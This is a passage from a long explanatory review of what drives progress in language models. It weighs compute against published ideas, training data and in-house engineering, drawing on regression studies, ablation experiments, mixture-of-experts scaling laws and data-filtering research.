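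The 80 to 90 percent figure comes from breaking down a single model's score. For the best model in a period, Mertens and colleagues add up the terms of the equation and divide each by the total. Compute makes up 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. These percentages depend partly on where one starts counting compute, which is a matter of convention because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts near 1e18 FLOP. If it started at 1e22, they would be about 52% and 81%, so compute's share would still rise between the two models.

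The change from one model to the next doesn't have this problem. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute grew about 5,000-fold and contributed +2.9. Shared progress contributed +0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta contributed +0.3. The remaining −1.3 is specific to the two models. For its compute, GPT-4.5 did worse by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

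More compute can thus account for more than the whole rise. In the fitted equation, GPT-4.5 would score about 73% without the shared progress and about 23% without the growth in compute. With the coefficients for the larger models of major developers, the contributions for the same two models are more even, at +1.7 for compute, +0.8 for shared progress and +0.7 for the developer. Compute is still the largest contribution, but it no longer accounts for the whole rise by itself.

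Below the frontier, the gains came entirely from shared progress and developer effects, not compute. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a score of 15%. The compute needed fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress contributed +0.7 to that result and developer effects +0.8, which offset the −1.4 from using less compute. When the team included small developers, the fall was 8,000-fold. The ideas and know-how of this period therefore show up much more clearly in small models than in the best ones.

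### Ideas and data inside the compute term

Published ideas may still be important at the frontier despite these results. The regression explains differences between models, so it cannot measure the benefit of an idea that every developer already uses. The transformer was the standard design long before October 2022, so its benefit is in the constant β0. Hoffmann and colleagues had also published the Chinchilla rule some months before that date. The period term can capture only methods that spread between late 2022 and early 2025, so a small period term does not show how much older papers contributed.

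The value of compute depends on those older ideas too. β measures the gain from a tenfold increase in compute for developers who already had the transformer and knew how to divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. If newer ideas had made compute more productive during the sample, β should have risen. Mertens and colleagues tested this and found no statistically significant change. Their estimate rose from 0.642 in the first period to 0.802 in the last, but the standard error of the difference was 0.193, so the data are consistent with either no change in β or a large increase.

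The compute term also includes data, because the team calculates C as 6 × N × D. If a developer doubles its training text at the same model size, C doubles, and the regression attributes the better score to scaling. The calculation is correct, since processing more text takes more compute. But buying chips does not provide the text, so a large share for "scaling" combines two of the four inputs, compute and data, and a firm's advantage in collecting data can be counted as compute.

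Whitfill's objection also applies here in a weaker form. The developer term removes any advantage a firm kept throughout the sample. But if a firm improved its methods halfway through and, encouraged by the results, paid for a much larger run, some of the gain from its better methods will be counted as an effect of compute.

The team's replies mostly concern the form of the equation. Its breakdown of the variance barely changed when it used quarters or a smooth trend instead of the three periods, and its results were very similar when it converted scores with a different curve. On MATH Level 5, a test of hard mathematics problems, the factor for shared progress rose from 7.5 to 11, while compute's share of the top score fell from 75% to 73%. These checks make it unlikely that an arbitrary choice of curve or benchmark produced the main result, but they don't address which inputs went into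 C.

### Guesses about closed models

For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is 10^27.6, or about 4e27 FLOP. That is eight times the 5e26 FLOP of Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list.

Part of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may come from an overestimate of its training compute. If it used 5e26 FLOP and the coefficients stayed the same, compute would contribute +2.2 instead of +2.9 to the rise since Llama 2 70B, and the puzzling −1.3 for the individual models would shrink to −0.6. Compute would still be the largest contributor by a wide margin.

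To address this worry, the team repeated the analysis without the 16 models. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with published specifications, then becomes the top model, and the team reports that scaling remains the main source of progress. But this check is less reassuring because its figures are inconsistent. The listed contributions are +1.5 for compute, +0.7 for shared progress, −0.3 for the developer and −0.7 for the model, which add up to +1.2. The stated total is +2.5, and the two models' scores imply a rise of about 1.8.

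The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is also doubtful. Mertens and colleagues use 10^25.8, or about 6.3e25 FLOP. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites an Epoch AI estimate about 17 times lower, 3.8e24, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model in the same series. The higher figure probably comes from a formula that counts all of a model's parameters, whereas DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only a fraction of them for each token. With the lower figure and the same β, compute would contribute only about +0.5 to the rise from Llama 2 70B, and most of the improvement would have come from better methods, data and engineering. Refitting the regression with corrected figures might also change β, so +0.5 is only a rough estimate. Still, this is the one frontier comparison that avoids guesses about closed models, and it gives much weaker support to compute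 than the comparison with GPT-4.5.

### What a developer effect contains

The same regression is the best available evidence that some firms get more out of their compute than others. DeepSeek is an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as small developers and Microsoft about 60 times as efficient, although the correction to DeepSeek's compute would raise its figure. The differences remain when the team measures time in other ways, so they are unlikely to result from when each firm released its models.

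Mertens and colleagues count data, fine-tuning methods, engineering and "teacher models" (the larger models used in distillation) as part of this advantage. A teacher model amounts to compute that the firm used earlier. Rivals can't get a dataset from a paper. An unpublished method is an idea that could spread if the firm described it or its employees moved elsewhere. Microsoft's lead could reflect data more than anything else, since its Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic text.

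For the firms that matter most at the frontier, the estimates are too imprecise to use. OpenAI's term is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, which converts to a factor of about 10, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 550. OpenAI could therefore be far more efficient than a small developer, or less efficient. The terms for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. The team's finding that developer-specific advantages added only +0.3 at the frontier comes from subtracting Meta's estimate from one of these imprecise estimates.

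Models from the same firm also differ in efficiency. Among the major developers, models at the 90th percentile get 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th, after controlling for developer and date. Specialization and fine-tuning account for some of this difference, and Mertens and colleagues also mention experimentation and uncertainty about how a training run will turn out. A firm with secret methods evidently doesn't get the same benefit from them every time. The model term would also absorb any advantage a firm gained or lost during the sample period, because the developer term is constant over time.

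### The missing reasoning models

The team left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data did not include the compute they use while answering. Counting only their training compute would have made them look more efficient than they are. When the team added them back as a check, the breakdown of the variance stayed the same. Progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

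This omission matters more now than when the sample ended in March 2025, because reasoning models now lead the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, the last of the top models in the regression, scores 2.09 on that scale, and GPT-5 in its strongest setting scores 2.65. That difference is about a typical year's gain at the frontier, and OpenAI achieved it with less training compute.

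## Training experiments on architectures and methods

Released models differ in data, budget and methods at the same time, which makes the statistical estimates hard to interpret. In a training experiment, researchers can change one method and keep everything else the same. Whitfill recommended such experiments to avoid the bias he described. Few people outside the large firms can afford to experiment at the frontier, so the published experiments mostly use small models, and their results have to be extrapolated to large ones.

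### From an ablation to a compute-equivalent gain

In an ablation, a researcher removes or reverts one component of a system to measure what it contributed. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues took a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They trained each resulting model on 20 tokens per parameter and tried several learning rates, since an older component may need different settings. They compared how much compute the models needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved. A newer component's compute-equivalent gain is the compute needed with the older component divided by the compute needed with the newer one.

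| Newer component | Purpose | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Adapts the size of the adjustments to each parameter | SGD, which uses one size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
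| SwiGLU | The nonlinear function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments during training | Inverse square-root schedule | Under 1.05 |

Researchers usually combine such gains by multiplying them. To test this, the team reverted four components at once: the normalization, the position encoding, the nonlinear function and the learning-rate schedule. They call the result the retro transformer, and it is similar to the design that Google researchers published in 2017. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the team measured 1.33 times. For the whole series of changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

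The team thinks components depend on each other, so an old one hurts performance more in a modern network than in the network it came from. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. If they are right, a list of published improvements, each with the gain its inventors measured, overstates what the improvements are worth together. The size of the overstatement is less certain. The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. Using individual runs instead, the team got 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not so far below the predicted 3.55.

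### The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer uses attention, a mechanism that lets each token draw directly on every earlier one, and it can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

To see how the designs compare as compute grows, Gundlach and his colleagues trained each of them at a range of sizes. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to about 20 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. For each design, the team took the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute and fitted a power law with a floor of 1.9:

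L(C) − 1.9 = k · C^(−α)

| Design | k | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

These fits make it possible to calculate the gain at any scale. Suppose a transformer (T) uses compute C. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute an LSTM (L) would need gives the ratio between them:

gain(C) = (k_L/k_T)^(1/α_L) · C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

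If the two exponents were equal, C would drop out and the gain would be the same at every scale. For the retro transformer and the LSTM, C is raised to a power of about 0.33, so the gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, from about 6 at 1e15 FLOP to 60 at 1e18 and 1,300 at 1e22. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute.

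The team directly observed the start of this growth, with the modern transformer's lead over the LSTM rising from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 26 at a loss of 4.4. (Ho's figure of 6.3 comes from the first version of the paper.) The retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and so do transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD. The refinements since 2017 that the team tested therefore seem to give a small, fairly constant gain, at least at the scale of these experiments.

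### Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent innovation in the analysis is the switch from Kaplan scaling, which puts most of a budget increase into model size, to Chinchilla scaling, which increases model size and training text equally. With 1e22 FLOP, Kaplan scaling gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. Gundlach's team used an equation from Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives an optimum of about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. That is about 64 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20.

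The team calculated this comparison without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' equation was correct, used it to predict the loss of a model that followed Kaplan's rule, and calculated how much compute a model that followed Hoffmann's rule would need to match it. Their formula gives almost no reduction in compute near 1e19 FLOP, a 1.8-fold reduction at 1e21, and about a 7-fold reduction at 1e23. The two rules therefore give similar results in the range Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and the older rule's disadvantage becomes clear only in much larger runs.

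*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the Chinchilla rule was worth 8 to 16 months of progress, or a gain of about 2 to 4 times at that study's rate. The newer formula gives a similar gain for runs of 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP and a greater gain for larger runs.

This gain is unusual because it is measured against a mistake. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes developers' settings as roughly optimal all along, apart from this one error, which they corrected in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to the learning-rate schedule. Later studies cited by Gundlach's team attribute it to the small size of Kaplan's models, the parameters he left out of the count, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training. One open paper spread the mistaken rule and another corrected it, so a firm that had read neither might have lost less than the formula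 implies.

### Extrapolating to the compute of 2023

The team then multiplied the gains together at the compute they took as typical of notable models in 2023:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 352 comes from replacing an LSTM with a retro transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, and the factor of 3.7 comes from switching to the Chinchilla rule. The remaining 2.6 covers everything else, and is roughly the measured 1.33 for the modern refinements times the 2 that the team allowed for mixture-of-experts designs. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations make up 88% of the total gain (72% for the transformer and 16% for the Chinchilla rule), and the rest makes up 12%.

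These figures are from the revised paper, but some sources still give older ones. The first version gave a total of 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025. The listing of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 still gives 6,930. A forum post, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, repeats the earlier claim that the two innovations account for 91% of the gains up to 2025. The revision halved the total for 2023 but barely changed the two innovations' share.

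The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 regression study's estimate of 22,000. The team suggests that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could explain the gap. The 22,000 is itself an extrapolation, so the true gap may be smaller.

The team's uncertainty is larger than the gap. Their largest transformers used about 1e17 FLOP, but the factors above come from extending their formulas to about 1e22, which is 100,000 times as much. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 1e16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The curves fit the measurements very closely, but that is weak evidence that they stay straight over five more orders of magnitude. 1e22 FLOP was also far below the frontier in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate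 for GPT-4 is 2,000 times higher, and at that scale the same fits would put the transformer's lead over the LSTM above a factor of 10,000.

Uneven tuning is another weakness, because the machine-learning community spent years finding good settings for large transformers but has published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach's team started from the settings of a strong 2017 LSTM and found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, hurt performance when there was plenty of training text. Removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The team admits that other settings might narrow the gap further or change the exponent. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a study found settings that made the difference very small. However, the team's exponent for the modern transformer falls within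 the range that another group found with similar methods.

### The rate of progress depends on the reference method

Scale-dependent gains make the rate of progress difficult to state, because it depends on the baseline. The team considers a case in which developers use the same design every year, a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, and increase only the training compute, which grows 4.2 times a year in their data. The design's efficiency relative to an LSTM would improve by about 63% a year, because the transformer's lead grows with compute. Its efficiency would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

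Comparing each year's models with an LSTM would therefore show steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had come up with a new idea since 2017. The regression on released models from 2012 to 2023 used the same rate of improvement for every year, so some of the improvement it attributes to time may have come from more compute making an old idea more valuable. The regression by Mertens and colleagues has the opposite limitation, because the recent models it covers already share the transformer's advantage.

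Software progress can therefore be fast even when there are few new ideas. Older ideas still mattered, since progress would have been much slower without the transformer.

### Published ideas that needed more compute

These experiments support both sides of the argument about compute and ideas. The first view is that growing compute budgets produced most of what looks like progress in methods. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026, develops this view. Using the first version's figures, it calculates that if training compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP, the efficiency gain by 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, or half as much progress on a logarithmic scale. The revised fits give a result of the same order for a budget of 1e18 FLOP.

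On the other view, nearly all of the gain came from two ideas that their inventors published. A developer with 1e22 FLOP in 2023 who still used LSTMs would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute to match a rival with a well-proportioned retro transformer. Training compute grows 4.2 times a year, so that gap equals five years of growth. Even at 1e18 FLOP, the transformer provides most of the remaining 155-fold gain. More chips made the idea more valuable, but a firm without it would have needed years to acquire enough chips to get the same result.

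Both views are correct about what happened, but neither settles how much publication added. The experiments do show that some published ideas help far more than others. A developer without access to one of the tested refinements would usually have missed a gain of a few tens of percent, whereas losing the transformer would have meant missing a gain of a factor of hundreds or more, which would have increased every year as budgets grew. A firm that keeps an idea like the transformer secret therefore denies its rivals a larger gain than it can measure now, although Forethought argues that a growing gain also makes the idea easier for others to find.

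### Advances that depend on compute and advances that don't

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mainly by reading the original papers. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives a large benefit at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute.

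They place the transformer in the second group and estimate its gain at 20 to 50 times, based on the translation experiments in the 2017 transformer paper. In one experiment, the transformer needed 3.3e18 FLOP and the best earlier system 7.7e19, a ratio of 23. In another, the figures were 2.3e19 and 1.2e21, a ratio of 52. These ratios are a check on Gundlach's fits, which predict about 90 and 175 for a transformer trained with those amounts of compute. The measured ratios are about a quarter to a third of the predictions. The comparison is loose, because translation is a different task and the rival systems weren't all LSTMs, but it raises the possibility that the extrapolated gains are several times too high.

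Sanderson and colleagues class layer normalization and rotary position encoding as compute-independent advances and estimate a gain of about 1.7 for each. They also tested several methods on two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps on the same text. Two of the methods, sparse and multi-query attention, are variants of the transformer's attention mechanism that use fewer computing resources. FlashAttention performs the standard attention calculation in an order that suits the chip's memory.

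| Method | Group | Gain, about 50M parameters | Gain, about 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results support the framework less strongly than Sanderson and colleagues say. The combined gain from the methods classed as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model became about twice as large. If that continued, the gain would soon disappear. The compute-dependent methods improved with size, as predicted, but only to the point where they did no harm. Two of the reported gains are also inconsistent with the team's definition of a gain. In the larger model, sparse and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss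 than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1.

Their claim that the biggest advances depend on compute therefore rests on the survey of published results. Henry Josephson, one of the team, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI. He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances, and notes that nearly all of these advances are the transformer and its derivatives. He concludes that firms with a lot of compute have a research advantage, because they can test methods that look useless at small scale. He reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and replies that experiments the leading firms consider small now use dozens or hundreds of their best chips, far more than independent researchers can get.

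### Mixture-of-experts models

The history of mixture-of-experts models is relevant to that disagreement. These models replace the transformer's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters, with many separate networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts, so the model can have many more parameters without using more compute per token.

Gundlach's team did not test this design. They assumed it gives a constant gain of at most 2x, based on earlier comparisons with "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Experiments that measured the gain directly disagree about its size, and at first they disagreed about whether it grows or shrinks with model size. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that the benefit of routing shrinks as models get larger, but projected that some would remain above 900 billion parameters.

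Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mostly in Warsaw, reported the opposite. The team points out that the earlier study trained all its models on the same 130 billion tokens, too few for the larger ones, and kept the size of each expert fixed. They varied both the number of tokens and the expert size in over 100 experiments, with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. Their equations predict that the best mixture-of-experts model trained with 1e20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. The predicted factor exceeds 40 above 1e25 FLOP, which is far more compute than they used to train any model.

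The best test at a realistic size comes from the Chinese firm Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models and fitted an equation for the gain in compute efficiency from using a mixture-of-experts model instead of a dense one. They found that the gain rises with compute, and the equation predicted a gain of more than 7 at 1e22 FLOP. They then trained two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Its training run used around 5e21 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much as any run in Gundlach's experiments.

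The estimates still differ widely. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) illustrates its measure of savings with a 40% saving at 1e20 FLOP, which is a gain of only a factor of 1.7, while Krajewski and colleagues give a factor of 20 for the same compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, not the exponent, so the gain would hardly depend on scale.

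Where researchers do find that the gain from mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute, it grows slowly. A rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude is about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, and the equation fitted by Tian and colleagues implies roughly 25%. The transformer's lead over the LSTM doubles with each tenfold increase. Mixture-of-experts designs thus support the claim that gains can grow with scale, but their gains grow much more slowly than the transformer's.

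Forethought argues that Gundlach's team underestimates the scale-dependent share by treating this gain as a constant factor of 2. A gain of 7 would raise the 2023 total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, close to the result of the 2024 regression. But the better recipes appeared in 2024 and 2025, so they can't explain efficiency gains that models had achieved by 2023, and they matter more for later years.

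These studies also weaken the idea that only frontier firms can discover such methods. Krajewski and colleagues worked mainly at a university and a Polish research institute, published their code, and used models far below the frontier. Such models were enough because the growth shows up in a series of modest experiments, as long as the larger models are also trained on more text. The 2022 study missed it with a less suitable design, so more compute alone would not have been enough.

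### What a count of operations leaves out

All these experiments measure the compute needed to reach a given pre-training loss, so they miss some of the most important in-house engineering. FlashAttention doesn't change the result of the calculation, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1. But it cut the training time of the larger model in Sanderson's experiments from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention has no measurable gain in training, but in its inventor's experiments it made a model produce text about 12 times as fast. Both methods are public. Firms also have unpublished ways of getting more useful work from the same chips, and experiments like these wouldn't measure those gains either.

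Gundlach's team acknowledges that some methods with little effect on efficiency can make training more stable, and that others make very large runs possible by dividing the work among many chips. A model of 29 million parameters needs neither. Their experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence about methods that mainly help with long texts.

The team ran no experiments on training data or post-training. It cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but that shift came after the period it studied. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind those models probably depends on scale too. This training can only reward a model on tasks where it already succeeds some of the time, and small models rarely succeed at hard tasks. Forethought considers the evidence only suggestive,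 because no study has measured how the gain changes with compute.

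## Training experiments and arguments on data

Gundlach's experiments left out the effect of better data. The regression on models from 2012 to 2023 probably missed much of it too, because it measured loss on texts such as Wikipedia articles. A model trained on thousands of worked mathematics problems may be hardly better at predicting Wikipedia text, but it will do much better on a mathematics test.

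### The argument that most algorithmic progress is data progress

Forecasters often divide AI progress into compute and a remainder they call algorithmic. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large part of this remainder is data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, whose architecture and training set-up he describes as practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3's developers added huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure.

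This comparison does not isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset is also larger, which means more training compute. The result also depends on the choice of test. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 knows far more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures. He makes an exception for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which he considers a real algorithmic advance, though one that depends heavily on datasets.

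Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence, but he suggests that researchers could get some by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both an old and a new dataset, using the same compute every time. He would bet heavily that the dataset makes the bigger difference.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a training experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text dataset and one openly published model recipe, which covers the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages selected through Reddit votes, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered set of web pages.

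Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP, varying model size to find the best balance between parameters and training text. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss would have been a poor measure for models trained on different text.

At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, or about 51% a year. Changing the recipe gave a gain of 3.7, or about 24% a year.

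Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16e18 FLOP. The sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variance in scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. Their figures for compute show more overlap. Independent gains would multiply to a factor of about 44 over the six years, but the measured gain from changing both was about 15, or 1.57 times a year. Adopting the 2025 recipe would therefore reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.25 for a developer who already had the 2025 data, while adopting the data would reduce it by a factor of about 4 for one who already had the recipe. A Shapley division of the combined gain attributes about 72% to data and 28% to the recipe.

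The advantage for data depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han think such material helps little with multiple-choice questions written in ordinary English, and they expect that different collections would have done best on coding tests. The recipe figure is less certain than its error bars imply, because they tuned the learning rate but few other settings. They did not test synthetic or expert-written data. Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better selection from a fixed archive can improve results.

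The larger problem is scale, since GPT-4 used about 2 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because they think its main contribution was to make it possible to use more compute. As models and chip clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and methods such as mixture-of-experts designs and FlashAttention help developers get past these limits. These limits rarely affect a run of 1e19 FLOP. Patel and Han also suspect that experiments on small models overstate the value of good data, because a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text. Both caveats suggest that data accounts for a smaller share of progress at the frontier.

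### What the efficiency figures contain

Steven Byrnes reached similar numbers by a rougher method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He divides what people call algorithmic progress into five parts. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, come to less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He thinks methods that let models handle long texts are probably very important, but he can't put a number on them. Fitting the training to particular hardware saves a lot of money, but the savings are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. The last two parts are better data and changes such as step-by-step reasoning, which give models new abilities and don't fit a measure of efficiency.

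Work on hardware utilization is easy to count twice. Suppose a firm runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical maximum. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and utilization drops to 40%, until its engineers restore it to 60%. Someone inside the firm may record this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a utilization of 60% has already included that work, so multiplying the estimate by the 1.5-fold gain counts it again. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain every year includes a good deal of this double counting, though he admits that he has no experience training language models and that Amodei has a great deal.

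As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts its training cost at $73 and GPT-2's at about $43,000, a 600-fold difference over seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (fitting to hardware) × 8 (better data)

The 8 is a guess, and he chose the factors so they would multiply to 600. Patel and Han later measured 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes over nearly the same years, so his guesses were about right for models of roughly that size.

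### Data quality at larger scale

Bigger models make data both scarcer and more forgiving of poor quality. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation shows why a developer can't replace text with compute indefinitely. Suppose a run divides its budget optimally between N parameters and D tokens, and the developer wants to reach the same loss with less text, D′, by using an enormous model. Even an infinitely large model only removes the penalty for size, A/N^α. The remaining penalty then has to equal the two original ones together:

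B/D′^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

At the optimum, α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, which gives:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, extra compute can offset at most about an 8.5-fold reduction in training text. Patel puts the factor at about 10 in his June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. On either estimate, a developer with a twentieth of the text could not match the original model with any amount of compute.

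However, the equation treats all tokens as equally useful, while developers discard most of the web as too poor to train on. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this filtering helps. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the text if necessary. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long they trained it. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample.

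Mohri and colleagues found that large models could learn even from documents with their words in random order. When they added such documents to the training sample, a model with 330 million parameters ended up better than one trained on the original sample alone, except with the largest addition, while small models only got worse. The researchers think the larger model learned which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

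As the sample grows, a model needs more passes through it before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670 million tokens but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a full archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would outperform text filtered with RefinedWeb, a common set of filters, at about 1e30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or nearly five years of growth in training compute at the current rate. The model would also be unusually large. With four passes through the archive, 1e30 FLOP would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters, while Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion.

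Filtering still helps at present scales. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 on 172 billion tokens from three web collections, and text selected by a new filter gave clearly better results on eight tasks than a random selection of the same size. Filtering did not reduce the amount of training text in this comparison, whereas Mohri and colleagues studied what happens when it leaves a large model with too little text to train on.

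If they are right, the gain from filtering data shrinks as compute grows, unlike the gain from the transformer. Published filters would then become less valuable at the frontier, while new text or tasks would become more valuable. Their experiments covered only pre-training with dense models, so they don't show whether the same is true of post-training data.

### Public methods and private datasets

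Whether secrecy matters depends on what kind of data produced the gains. The gain of 12 in Patel and Han's experiment came entirely from public collections, and anyone can copy the methods used to build them. Ryan Greenblatt, whom they cite, points out that researchers can find many improvements of this kind by training models on different selections of data and seeing which model does best. A firm with enough compute could probably rediscover a rival's secret data filter this way.

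Expert-written data and reinforcement-learning environments are harder to get. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website or a software project, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader checks the results. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that over 35 companies now build them, and most sell them to laboratories under exclusive contracts. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.) A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Releasing a model's parameters doesn't release its training data. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released the parameters of Inkling, which it had trained on 45 trillion tokens, but Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document about the data.

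The methods for building environments are less secret than the environments themselves. Kourabi and Patel describe a public procedure called SWE-rebench, which turns past software changes on the code-sharing site GitHub into tasks. It keeps a change only if at least one test failed before the change and passed afterwards, with no new failures. About 450,000 changes yielded 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. A laboratory can use the same procedure on private code that its rivals have never seen.

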